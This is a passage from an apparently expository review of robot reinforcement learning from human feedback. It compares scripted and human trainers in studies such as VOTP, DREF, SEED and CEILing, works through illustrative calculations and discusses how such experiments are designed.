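*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on each label. Its method, VOTP, uses ten labelled pairs to infer labels for 10,000 to 50,000 more.

First, a network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that clips of similar behaviour get similar lists. The program then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones using optimal transport, a mathematical method that here finds the matching with the smallest total distance between lists.

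Suppose the trainer preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to guess between C and D. Every clip has a weight of 0.5 to share out. The cheapest plan might match the clips like this:

| | Clip C | Clip D |
|---|---|---|
| Clip A (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The resemblance of C to A and D to B gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in favour of C, and the reverse match gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in favour of D. The difference is 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, so the program picks C with a score of 0.6. It adds up these differences over all the labelled pairs and keeps only guesses that score above a threshold, set between 0.35 and 0.45 for the arm tasks.

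This makes VOTP a hard test of human labels, since one bad answer in ten can spread to thousands of guesses. Luu and colleagues ran it with scripted labels and again with human ones. Four people with no robotics background labelled the clips for four Meta-world arm tasks. The human labels for hopping and walking came from Kim and colleagues' published work.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels |
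|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking robot, medium and expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Walking robot, recordings from early training | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two identical scores of 57.6 look like a copying error, but the paper's main results give the same figure for both tasks.

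Scores averaged three points lower with human labels than with scripted ones, and almost all of the difference came from the walking robot, which experts labelled. On the four arm tasks, which novices labelled, the average success rate was 67.2 per cent with human labels and 67.6 with scripted ones. These results don't show that novices are better trainers, because the two groups labelled different tasks.

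In these tasks, the arm succeeded 51 per cent of the time even when Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero, because the learning algorithm keeps the policy close to the recordings. Training with labels could do worse than this. An ordinary reward model trained on just the ten scripted answers lowered success to 31 per cent, and direct preference-based policy optimization, which trains the policy without a reward model, managed 40 per cent with the same number of answers. VOTP reached 67 per cent with human labels, well above all of these, so the four people must have answered sensibly.

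The result rests on only about forty human answers, ten for each task. Success rates also varied so much between runs that, by a rough calculation, the data would fit a true gap of five or six points in either direction.

On the walker, the loss most likely happened because ten answers were too few. In one of the two sets, the robot scored 90.8 with human labels, lower than the 100.7 it scored with every reward set to zero. But when Kim and colleagues used 100 of their own labels for that set, even the plain network scored 108, about the same as with scripted labels. With 500 labels for the other set, the plain network did better with human labels than with scripted ones. The learning methods differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the experts' answers were good enough in larger numbers.

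### One robot, every possible result

All three groups used a public set of recordings of the hopping robot, taken from a policy's early training, and all three used implicit Q-learning. Their results contradict one another:

| Study | Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Plain network | 63 | 12 |
| Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer | 94 | 85 |
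| Yuan and colleagues | Plain network | 70 | 87 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Transformer | 64 | 23 |

Luu and colleagues found scripted labels ineffective on this set, even in large quantities, and used Kim and colleagues' human labels for their main results. VOTP scored 91 with those human labels.

Human labels led to much worse, slightly worse or better results than scripted labels, depending on the study and the reward model. The two groups of trainers were different, which could explain some of this variation. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, labels from the same crowd produced both the best and the worst score when only the reward model changed. A large gap on one task with one reward model is therefore weak evidence about human labels in general.

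### A crowd that wants different things

Zhou and Biyik used scripted labels for most tests of their method of choosing questions. When they switched to Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels, none of the five methods they compared predicted the answers well, and choosing questions for their expected information worked no better than choosing them at random. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd labels mix several preferences, which a model of a single trainer can't represent.

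Suppose a dataset mixes labels from a crowd in which 60 per cent always prefer the faster of two arm movements and 40 per cent always prefer the gentler one. Each person is perfectly predictable, but a model that doesn't know who is answering can do no better than predict the fast movement with probability 0.6, for an average loss of 0.67. Giving each movement a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.69. More answers don't lower the loss, because the model has already learned everything that a single reward can express.

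Carelessness could produce the same figures. If everyone preferred the fast movement but pressed the wrong key 40 per cent of the time, the best possible loss would again be 0.67. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to know who gave each answer and check whether each person was consistent. Yuan and colleagues' filter should have removed the most careless workers, which makes the mixture more plausible, but Zhou and Biyik didn't test their explanation.

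The robots in *Uni-RLHF* nevertheless learned reasonably well from such labels. Training a policy requires only labels that show which behaviour people usually prefer, and a 60 per cent majority is enough. The arm in the example would learn to move fast, although 40 per cent of its trainers would dislike the result.

### Scoring people by the program's standard

All of these comparisons score the trained robot by the task reward or by whether it completed the task, so the scores would not reflect a person's dislike of the robot's behavior. In most of them, the scripted trainer computes its answers from the same measure, which puts a person who wants something else at a disadvantage.

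Human labels can score lower than scripted ones on the walking task because trainers may judge qualities that the task reward doesn't measure. The reward adds forward speed and a bonus for staying up, and subtracts a penalty for effort. Kim and colleagues also told trainers to mark down abnormal walking, such as moving on one leg. Suppose hopping on one leg earns 100 points and a normal walk earns 90. A trainer who follows the instructions will teach the normal walk, and human labels will look ten points worse on the benchmark.

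Kim and colleagues defend using the task reward as a measure by noting that their trainers were experts in the field. The trainers probably did understand the task, but they could understand it perfectly and still care about how the robot walks. Christiano and colleagues were more careful. They use the reward as a measure when people's preferences can be assumed to follow it. For goals that no reward captures, they state the goal in words and have a person judge how well the robot meets it.

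Arm tasks suffer less from this problem, because hardly anyone would dispute whether the can is in the bin. But a success rate leaves out everything else a person might care about, such as whether the arm knocked over a glass on the way. The near-tie on Luu and colleagues' arm tasks shows that novices' answers can train an arm to open a drawer about as reliably as a program's can, but not whether the arm opened it in the way those four people preferred.

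A second measure can show differences that a success rate alone would miss. In the driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues also looked at speed and comfort, and found that the policy trained on human labels drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

The scoring favours scripted labels, so when human labels do worse, the trainers may have made mistakes or may have wanted something other than what was scored. A tie or a win for human labels is more informative, because the trainers weren't necessarily judging by the standard used for scoring. The results for the four-legged walker, Breakout and the left turn are therefore stronger evidence for human labels than the hopping robot result is against them.

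### When it matters who answers

Using scripted labels instead of human ones matters least when everyone can see and agree on the outcome, and when there are enough labels to outweigh a few bad ones. Most of the arm and hand tasks meet both conditions. On those tasks, switching to scripted labels usually changed the result by a few points, so the reward model and the number of runs matter more to a researcher comparing two algorithms. Scripted labels are still risky for choosing between reward models, because the simpler models' performance dropped more when people provided the labels.

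Whether labels come from people or a script matters more when there are few of them, as with the walker, or when the task reward captures only short-term progress. In the second case, human labels can outperform scripted ones, reversing the usual ranking, because a script that labels by points or distance alone can't distinguish a promising position from a hopeless one. Human labels are then worth paying for even if the researcher cares only about the task reward. If the trainers want different things, the labels also depend on which trainers the researcher asks.

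The reassuring results for arms and hands all come from robots that learned from recordings. Staying close to the recordings limits how much a mistaken reward model can harm a policy, and a robot that learns by practising lacks this protection. Christiano and colleagues' robots learned by practising, and on some tasks a human label was only half as useful as a scripted one. None of these studies compared human and scripted labels for an arm that learns to handle objects by practising.

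## Two studies that moved from scripted trainers in simulation to people and real arms

An arm that learns by practising makes thousands of small movements, far more than a person can judge. Two early studies from Stanford University, with five researchers in common, tried to reduce the number of judgements needed. Both used scripted trainers in simulation, then people with a real arm. In the study Zhang and colleagues presented in December 2022, the program selected when to prompt the trainer for a judgement. In Hiranaka and colleagues' 2023 study, each judgement covered a much longer movement.

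### A second description of the scene

A gripper is hardly ever in exactly the same position twice, so a program can't usefully count how often the trainer has judged each position. Zhang and colleagues therefore also described each moment with a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them as a string of ones and zeros. An expert chooses in advance which facts the graph records, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball or is to the left of the hoop. The policy for the ball-and-hoop arm still used its four-number state.

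Three such facts give 2³ = 8 descriptions, or abstract states, each covering many exact positions. Zhang and colleagues assume that people judge an arm by facts like these and pay little attention to its coordinates. They concede that different trainers probably use different facts, but their program uses only the expert's list.

### When DREF asks for a verdict

Their method for good and bad signals is DREF (Dual Representation-based Evaluative Feedback). It asks for a verdict in abstract states where the program predicts verdicts badly or has received few of them. Each abstract state g gets the score

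U(g) = E(g) + c √(2 ln N / N(g)).

E(g) is the average squared difference between the verdicts the program predicted in state g and the ones it received. N is the number of verdicts so far, N(g) is the number given in state g, and c sets how much extra weight a rarely judged state gets. The program ranks the states by score and requests a verdict only when the arm is in one of the top k.

The formula comes from a gambling problem. Someone with a row of slot machines and a limited number of coins should favour the machines that have paid well, but also try those he has hardly played. DREF uses prediction error in place of the payout. Suppose the trainer has given 100 verdicts and c is 0.5:

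| Abstract state | Verdicts so far | Average error | Bonus for rarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the ball left of the hoop | 60 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Holding the ball right of the hoop | 35 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Holding the ball above the hoop | 5 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

With k = 1, the program requests verdicts only when the ball is above the hoop. With k = 2, it also requests them when the ball is on the right, where it already has plenty but still predicts them badly.

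The arm learns to choose movements with a high value of Q + λĤ, where Q is the estimated future task reward, Ĥ is the predicted verdict and λ is a weight. Knox and Stone's most effective way of combining task reward with human feedback on Mountain Car had the same form. DREF therefore supplements a task reward, and the real arm also needed a task reward.

The rule has a weakness that a scripted trainer is unlikely to expose. If a person's verdicts in some state are half good and half bad for no reason the program can detect, the program's best prediction is 0 and the squared error stays at 1. DREF then keeps asking about movements the person can't judge consistently. The information-gain rule used in preference learning avoids this because it assigns no value to a question whose answer is random.

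### The simulated test

In simulation, the trainer was a program that had already mastered the task. It answered +1 if the value of the learner's movement was at least a fraction α of the value of the movement the program would have made itself, and −1 otherwise. If the program's own movement was worth 50 and α was 0.9, any movement worth 45 or more received +1. The researchers raised α during training, so a movement worth 47 could receive +1 early on and −1 later. Human trainers also raise their standards, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, but they respond to how well the learner is doing, while this program followed a schedule.

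Zhang and colleagues compared DREF with programs that asked at random, at every step or with a probability of 50 or 25 per cent. DREF earned about as much reward during training as the program that asked at every step, with far fewer verdicts:

| Simulated task | Share of steps with a verdict | Reduction in verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Land a spaceship between two flags | 6.2% | about 16 times |
| Move the gripper to a marked area | 1.6% | about 62 times |
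| Drop a ball into a hoop | 8.4% | about 12 times |

Each result is an average of five runs. DREF also outperformed requesting feedback at random on half or a quarter of the steps. Extra verdicts from this trainer evidently continued to help, at least when the program requested them at random.

### What changed when people answered

Six people trained the real arm on each of two tasks, reaching and placing. Each person used DREF and random feedback requests at 25 and 50 per cent of steps, in random order, and could decline to answer. In reaching, DREF requested feedback at 13.8 per cent of steps and did about as well as random requests at 50 per cent. In placing, it requested feedback at 17 per cent of steps and did much better than every alternative.

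Those shares are higher than in simulation, but the runs were far shorter. The simulated placing task ran for about 100,000 steps, so 8.4 per cent came to roughly 8,400 requests, more than anyone could have answered. The real one ran for about 2,500 steps, so 17 per cent came to only about 425.

The six people also supplied information that a scripted trainer can't. The table gives their averages, with survey ratings on a five-point scale and times presumably in minutes. The estimated share of requests declined assumes runs of 1,200 steps for reaching and 2,500 for placing.

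| Task and requests | Training time | Requests declined | Estimated share declined | Overall experience | Mental ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, random 25% | 20.2 | 54.5 | 18% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Reaching, random 50% | 26.6 | 89.8 | 15% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Reaching, DREF | 16.1 | 22.2 | 13% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Placing, random 25% | 36.9 | 156.7 | 25% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Placing, random 50% | 46.1 | 421.5 | 34% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
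| Placing, DREF | 25.0 | 119.7 | 28% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

People preferred training with DREF, and it took less of their time. Zhang and colleagues cite the lower number of declined requests as support for this, but the number fell mostly because DREF made fewer requests. In the placing task, the estimated share of requests that people declined was about the same with DREF as with random requests at a quarter of the steps, so DREF's requests were probably no easier to answer.

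Asking at half the steps worked poorly in the placing task, even though it produced about 830 verdicts, excluding declined requests, against about 305 for DREF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people made mistakes because the training was laborious and mentally demanding. This is plausible, since people declined a larger share of requests than when the program asked at a quarter of the steps, which would fit fatigue. But they rated the two conditions as equally easy, at 2.7, and the study didn't report how many verdicts were wrong.

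DREF may have asked at better moments. But in the simulated placing task, asking at random at every step worked as well as DREF, so timing alone didn't decide the outcome there, although it might matter more in a short run. The researchers could have checked for people's mistakes by having the scripted trainer from the simulation judge the same movements, then plotting its disagreement with each person over the session. If people were tiring, disagreement should have grown.

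Feedback on half the steps was useful in reaching but worked poorly in placing, and nobody tested full feedback on the real arm. These results therefore don't show when more feedback stops helping.

### Comparisons that differ in one fact

For preference learning, Zhang and colleagues used the same scene graph to decide which clips to compare. Their method, DRPL (Dual Representation-based Preference Learning), cuts a recording wherever the abstract state changes, so each clip shows one situation. Whole attempts are tiring to compare because the trainer has to weigh everything that happened in each, and clips of a second or two may start and end at meaningless points.

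The program then pairs clips whose abstract states differ in a single fact. For example, if the facts are whether the gripper holds the ball, is above the hoop and is open, the program might pair a clip labelled 1-0-0 with one labelled 1-1-0. The closed gripper holds the ball in both clips and only its position over the hoop differs, so the trainer's answer shows how much they care about that position. If no such pair exists, the program takes the pair with the fewest differences. It works through the facts in turn, and each answer updates a probability distribution over possible rewards.

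The reward itself is simple, a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and learning means finding the weights. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones. It is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With two features, true weights of (2, 1) and estimated weights of (1, 2) give

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

In this example, a program that swaps the importance of the two features still scores 0.8. DRPL reached about 0.8 or more within 60 questions on all three simulated tasks, and did better than comparing random clips, whole attempts or pairs from the same abstract state. On the real arm, with six people per task and about 25 questions, it again beat random clips and same-state pairs. The researchers left out whole attempts there because comparing them took too long.

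In both settings, the recordings came from robots moving at random. The experiments measured the learned weights but did not use them to train a policy. Moving to a real arm was therefore a much smaller change than in the DREF experiment, where the arm had to improve by practising.

In reaching, people rated the robot's intelligence at 4.5 out of 5 with DRPL and 1.5 with randomly chosen clips, even though the arm moved at random in every recording. They were presumably responding to the questions, because a well-chosen comparison makes the robot seem to know what it wants to find out. They rated their overall experience almost the same, at 3.3 with DRPL and 3.2 with random clips.

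### Whose weights are the true ones?

Unlike a scripted trainer, a person has no known set of weights. The study's main text reports alignment scores for human trainers without defining their true weights.

They could be the researchers' own weights for the task. A high score would then mean that people answered as the researchers would have, and someone with different wishes would lower the score by answering honestly. In that case, the real-arm curves would show that DRPL recovers a stated goal quickly. Alternatively, the researchers could have asked each person how much each feature mattered. The score would then compare two descriptions of the same person's wishes, though people may be bad at putting numbers on them, and the curves would show that DRPL recovers what an individual wants.

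The distinction matters because people sometimes disagree with the designers' reward. *Residual Reward Models* describes comparisons where the movement with the higher total reward looked clumsy or indirect, and most of its five volunteers preferred the other clip. Five volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but a score based on the designers' weights would count every such answer as an error.

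### Judging a movement before it happens

DREF requests feedback less often, but the trainer still has to judge tiny movements. Hiranaka and colleagues developed SEED (Skill-based Evaluative Feedback), in which the arm chooses among primitive skills and the trainer judges each choice. The skills are reaching, picking, placing, pushing and opening the gripper. One network selects the skill and another selects where to perform it. A third predicts the trainer's verdict, as in TAMER, and SEED trains the first two to make choices with better predicted verdicts.

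One skill usually takes about 100 small steps, so judging a whole skill replaces about 100 separate judgements with one. It also makes long tasks feasible. Cooking a hot dog, the longest task in the study, takes about six skills. If an untrained policy had a one-in-ten chance of choosing each skill correctly, it would finish the task by luck about once in a million attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from a reward given only at the end. With SEED, the trainer can approve the first correct choice as soon as the policy proposes it.

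Skills also allow the trainer to judge before the arm moves, which Hiranaka and colleagues call evaluation without execution:

1. The program chooses a skill and a position.
2. The screen shows a camera picture of the table, with a red dot and line for the position and a green bar for the angle of the gripper.
3. The trainer presses a key for good or bad.
4. If she approves, the arm carries out the movement. If she rejects it, the arm stays where it is and the program proposes something else.

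In one example, the program proposes to pick up a broom but marks a point too far from the handle. The trainer can reject this immediately, without waiting for the arm to try the grasp and miss. At the start of training, she judges proposals from the picture alone, and she lets the arm move only when she is confident that the program's proposals are good.

Most early proposals are bad. If 5 per cent of the stored proposals are good, a random batch of 1,024 contains about 51 good ones, and the predictor can be mostly right by always predicting disapproval. SEED therefore draws equal numbers of good and bad examples. The real-arm version also adds a small scripted penalty to the human feedback, subtracting 0.1 when a proposed position is not near any relevant object.

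A trainer looking at the picture can see where the gripper will go, but not whether the object will slip. The method also depends on reliable, ready-made skills. SEED's skills move the gripper in straight lines between fixed points, and someone had to program them.

### SEED in simulation

Hiranaka and colleagues used different scripted trainers for SEED and TAMER in simulation. SEED's trainer applied hand-written rules about whether a skill suited the place the program had selected for it. TAMER's trainer was an already trained agent like the one Zhang and colleagues used, because rules for tiny movements are hard to write. Some of the difference between SEED's and TAMER's results could therefore come from their trainers.

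The comparison was otherwise sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning used neither skills nor evaluative feedback, TAMER used only feedback, and MAPLE used only skills. MAPLE-aff added to MAPLE a hand-designed bonus for using skills in suitable places.

All the methods that used skills or verdicts quickly learned to reach a fixed area. In stacking one block on another, SEED did far better than the rest, solving the task in 800,000 small steps, compared with the roughly four million that MAPLE's developers had reported for MAPLE-aff. At 100 small steps per skill, 800,000 steps require around 8,000 verdicts. A program can easily give that many, but a person would need a very long week.

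### SEED on a real arm

The real arm had three tasks: sweeping a toy into a dustpan with a broom, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking the hot dog. One person trained the arm twice on each task, and SEED learned all three. Hiranaka and colleagues also show the trained arm recovering from mistakes such as a failed attempt to pick up the sausage.

TAMER received the same number of judgements and never completed a task. The version tested chose small movements, and it also received the task reward when the arm succeeded. Sweeping takes two skills, picking up the broom and pushing, or about 200 small movements. With 500 judgements, a trainer could cover 250 complete sweeps by judging each skill, but only two and a half by judging each movement. TAMER's failure is therefore strong evidence that judging single movements is impractical for long tasks, but little evidence of how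 well TAMER would do if it could choose from the same skills.

The comparison with MAPLE-aff was more informative because MAPLE-aff also had the skills. The researchers tested SEED and MAPLE-aff on only the first part of the hot dog task, picking up the skillet. In 250 skill choices, SEED succeeded nine times on average and MAPLE-aff once. SEED also trained about ten times faster, because the robot spent no time on rejected proposals.

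Hiranaka and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever someone had to press the emergency stop to prevent damage, or had to reset the scene by hand because the task had become impossible. They divided the violations by the number of decisions:

| Task | TAMER, per 100 small steps | MAPLE-aff, per 100 skills | SEED, per 100 skills | TAMER, per 10,000 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 0.25 | 8.50 | 1.11 | 25 |
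| Toy in the drawer | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 26 |
| Hot dog | 0.49 | 3.54 | 0.51 | 49 |

TAMER was by far the most dangerous method when compared over about the same amount of movement. It looks safest in the published figures because one of its decisions covers only about a hundredth of a skill. The last column corrects for this by counting 10,000 small steps, about as much movement as 100 skills. Hiranaka and colleagues also warn that the published figures underestimate TAMER's risk.

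SEED's rate needs a similar correction if its decisions include rejected proposals, which can't cause harm because the arm never carries them out. Suppose the trainer approved one proposal in five. The 1.11 violations per 100 decisions in sweeping would then be about 5.6 per 100 movements, not far below MAPLE-aff's 8.5. SEED would still be safer to train, but mostly because its arm moves less, and the approved movements could still go wrong fairly often. Violations per finished training run would better measure the risk to someone standing next to the arm.

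The second attempt went much better than the first in all three tasks, and Hiranaka and colleagues conclude that trainers quickly learn to give better feedback. This is believable, and no scripted trainer could have shown it, but the evidence comes from six runs. If practice made no difference, the second run would still be better in all three tasks one time in eight. The researchers may also have improved the set-up between runs.

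### Trainer and world changed together

Both studies are persuasive demonstrations that a person can train a real arm this way. As evidence about scripted trainers they are much weaker, because the trainer and the world changed at the same moment. So did several other things:

| | Zhang and colleagues, simulation | Zhang and colleagues, real arm | Hiranaka and colleagues, simulation | Hiranaka and colleagues, real arm |
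|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer for verdicts | Trained agent | Six people per task | Rules for SEED, trained agent for TAMER | One person per task |
| Tasks | Spaceship, reaching, placing | Reaching, placing | Reaching, stacking | Sweeping, drawer, hot dog |
| Repetitions | 5 runs | 6 people | 5 runs | 2 runs |
| Main measure | Reward during training | Reward during training | Success rate | Number of successes |

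Hiranaka and colleagues used different tasks in simulation and on the real arm, and they increased SEED's training batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples. Zhang and colleagues used two of the same tasks in both settings, but the real runs were a small fraction of the length of the simulated ones.

Some invented success rates show why changing the trainer and the world together causes trouble:

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
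|---|---|---|
| Scripted trainer | 90% | 70% |
| Human trainer | 80% | 40% |

A study that measures only the top left (a program in simulation) and the bottom right (a person with a real arm) finds a drop of 50 points but can't show what caused it. The full set of four results shows that replacing the program with a person causes a drop of 10 points in simulation, and moving to a real arm causes a drop of 20 points with the program. The remaining 20-point drop appears only when both change. Perhaps the real arm is slow, and the trainer gets bored waiting for it as she wouldn't in simulation.

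The effects could also cancel if human verdicts were better than the program's but the hardware made learning harder. The two measured results might then be equal, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that neither change mattered.

### Changing one thing at a time

A 2022 experiment with another robot came closer to separating the causes. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people with little robot experience teach a Pepper humanoid to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Some rated each swing from one to five stars, while the others watched two swings and chose the better one.

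The learning algorithm differed between the two groups. With star ratings, the robot tried ten variations of its current movement, then shifted towards an average weighted in favour of the highly rated ones. With comparisons, it tried one random change and its exact opposite, then adopted whichever the person preferred. The researchers set both algorithms to narrow their search at a matching pace, to about 13 per cent of the starting range after 80 swings.

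The robot learned faster from comparisons, but that could have been because the algorithm that used them was better. Hindemith and colleagues therefore ran both algorithms again on the real robot, using camera measurements of the ball's distance from the cup in place of human feedback. Because the robot and the task stayed the same, they could conclude that the difference had come from how well people gave the two kinds of feedback.

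Another option is to check whether a scripted trainer ranks methods as people do. *Q-OIL* (2026) did this for interventions. Four people supervised an arm learning two tasks with each of six methods, and the researchers repeated the tests with three kinds of scripted supervisor. One kind stepped in when the arm's progress was too slow, as people had seemed to do. Tests with this supervisor ranked the six methods in the same order as the tests with people. Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But a scripted supervisor can produce the right ranking and still give a poor estimate of how often each method succeeds, which a robot buyer would want to know.

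### The missing four-way experiment

The ball-and-hoop task would suit a full comparison of scripted and human trainers, both in simulation and on a real arm. The scripted trainer needs only the gripper's position and whether it is open, and a real arm can measure both from its own joints. Zhang and colleagues could therefore have had the scripted trainer judge the real arm without adding cameras, although its standard for a good movement would come from simulated physics. Having people judge the simulated arm would have been easier still.

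A fair test would use one algorithm and the same number of steps in all four conditions. It would also need:

- The same answers available to every trainer. If people can decline to answer, the program should sometimes decline too.
- The same pace for people in both worlds. Otherwise a fast simulation would save them the waiting that makes real training tedious.
- Each person training both arms, half starting with the real one. People get better with practice, as SEED's second runs suggest.
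- A final test of every policy in both worlds, with nobody giving feedback.

The last requirement makes it possible to tell whether a policy trained on the real arm learned badly or learned well but faces a harder test.

The researchers should also store each verdict with the movement it refers to. They could then see where the person's verdicts differed from the program's, and whether the person became less consistent over the session.

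### How many trainers are enough?

Five computer runs with different random seeds show how much an algorithm's results vary by chance, but not how much people vary. Two runs by the same person add little information about that, because that person's habits affect both.

One successful trainer proves that the task can be taught. Six successes out of six are stronger evidence, but they are still just about compatible with a method that fails for four people in ten. If 60 per cent of people could train the arm, all six of a randomly chosen group would succeed nearly 5 per cent of the time. Volunteers at a robotics laboratory are also not a random sample of people.

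Six people are enough to detect a large and consistent difference. The probability that all six would do better with the same method by chance is 2/64, or about 3 per cent. For at least five of the six, it is 22 per cent. DREF's lead in the survey is large enough to take seriously. In the reaching task, people rated their experience 4.2 with DREF and 2.2 with requests at half the steps, with a standard error of 0.3 for each.

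Training time in placing is less certain. DREF's average was 25.0 with a standard error of 10.2, which implies a standard deviation between people of 10.2 × √6, or about 25, as large as the average. In reaching, the standard deviation was under 2.

The four-way experiment would need more people. When each person trains both arms, the number required depends on the average difference between her two results, relative to how much that difference varies from person to person. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the numbers are roughly:

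| Average difference, in standard deviations | Trainers needed |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 34 |

This is feasible because at 25 minutes per session, 34 people would use the real arm for about 14 hours, and ten runs with the scripted trainer would add about four. Recruiting people and putting the ball back would probably take longer than the training. In the invented example, the real arm widens the gap between human and scripted trainers by 20 points. Testing for a smaller effect would take more people.

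Researchers have since changed how they train real arms, so a new experiment should probably not copy the old algorithms. Torne and colleagues, for example, do not use trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared a person with machine judges, which isolated the judge's effect on real hardware. Neither Stanford study did this, but Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues did not run a matching test with a person judging a simulated arm.

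## People training real robot arms

In 2013, nearly a decade before people trained real arms with DREF and SEED, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal) described how one person used TAMER to train Nexi, a social robot on wheels at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nexi learned where to drive in relation to an object that the trainer moved around the room, but it did not handle anything. The program received only the object's distance and direction, and it chose between turning left, turning right, driving forward and staying still.

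Knox, the only trainer, used a remote control with one button for good and another for bad. He taught Nexi five behaviours by changing only which movements he praised and where he put the object. In one, the robot drove up to the object and stopped about two feet away, as a person might in conversation. In another, it turned from side to side, like a child having a tantrum, until it got the object back. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training, and the others took between 5 and 10.

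Nearly all the failed sessions were caused by mismatches between what Knox saw and what the program recorded. Nexi took a moment to respond to a new command, so the program would record a right turn while the robot was still visibly rolling forward, and it credited the turn with part of Knox's praise for rolling forward. Knox and colleagues made every action last at least 1.5 seconds to give Knox time to see and judge it. The other mismatch occurred when Knox moved the object out of range of the infrared cameras tracking it. The program kept using the object's last known position and stored his feedback under the wrong situation.

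An alarm for lost tracking solved the second problem, and Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. By then he also had another half day of practice and a better strategy, so the improvement was not due to the alarm alone. Neither problem is common in simulation, where the picture on the screen comes from the same numbers the program uses. A real arm can easily have both, because motors lag behind commands and a gripper can block the camera's view of what it is holding.

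### Corrections with a delete button

Bad movements also cost more on a real arm, which has to make them before a trainer can reject them. SEED avoids this by showing the trainer each movement in advance. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, let the trainer correct the arm as well as judge it. Their method, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), starts with ten demonstrations. The arm then practises while the trainer holds a gamepad, and the program gives every recorded step a weight q:

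- If the trainer does nothing, q is 1.
- If the arm goes wrong and she can't easily correct it, she presses a button and q is 0 until she presses it again.
- If she steers the arm back on course, q is the number of uncorrected steps so far divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each corrected step gets a weight of 9, so both kinds have the same total influence.

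The policy learns by minimising −q ln π(a | s), which makes each recorded action more likely in proportion to its weight q. A bad verdict only removes the action from the examples to imitate, whereas in COACH it pushes the policy away from that action.

Twelve people aged 24 to 32 practised with the controls for five minutes, then tested the method on a simulated arm. The table gives average success rates over four simulated tasks, such as unplugging a charger, and over four different tasks on a real arm, such as picking up a cube.

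| What the policy learns from | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations only | 38% | Not tested |
| Good and bad verdicts | 49% | Not tested |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 73% | 77% |
| Corrections and all other steps | 85% | 83% |
| Corrections and all other steps, except those marked bad (CEILing) | 92% | 89% |

Chisari and colleagues trained a real arm in 18 to 41 minutes per task, including the time to put the objects back. They left out policies trained on evaluative feedback alone because these performed too poorly and were unsafe to run.

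This result is discouraging for evaluative feedback, but Chisari and colleagues tested a weak form of it. A policy trained only to imitate its own better actions cannot learn a movement it has never made, and 100 practice attempts gave it little chance to improve. They also blame imprecise timing, since a trainer who presses the button a moment late leaves bad actions among the good ones.

Verdicts were more useful alongside corrections. In simulation, the participants marked only 1 to 7 per cent of steps as bad, yet removing those steps raised the average from 85 to 92 per cent. They said the button helped when they couldn't correct the arm, for instance because it was too awkward to steer. Sometimes no correction is possible, as when the object has fallen off the table.

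The evidence from the real arm is weaker. CEILing had a sizeable lead on only one task, picking up a cube, where it succeeded 98 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the next best policy. On the other three tasks it was at most two percentage points ahead of the next best policy, which in one case had only imitated 100 demonstrations. The twelve participants trained only the simulated arm, and Chisari and colleagues do not say who trained the real one.

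### Letting trainers name what they judge

Suppose a robot arm has to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it uses a spatula but drops the toast. In the other it plates the toast neatly, but with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. A trainer will find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and her answer won't show which part of the chosen attempt she liked.

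Torne and colleagues gave this example to explain Freeform Preference Learning, in which trainers compare whole attempts on each quality separately. If a trainer calls the attempts equal on a quality, the program drops that answer. The list of qualities is fixed for some tasks, and trainers write their own for others.

One reward model scores all the qualities. It is a vision-language model that receives a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" together with pictures from two cameras. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to each quality separately. Suppose the model gives the two attempts these scores:

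| Quality | Spatula, toast dropped | Fingers, toast plated neatly | Predicted chance that the trainer prefers the spatula attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene | 2 | −1 | 95% |
| Plating | −1 | 1 | 12% |

Training adds up the losses for each quality the trainer judged. If she prefers the spatula attempt for hygiene and the other for plating, the model learns that the spatula was right and the drop was wrong. A single overall judgement would raise or lower the score of everything in an attempt together.

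The model takes the quality as part of the question, so it can also use what it has learned about "speed" when someone writes "fast" or "efficient". Separate networks for each quality could not share learning in this way, and would need a fixed list of qualities.

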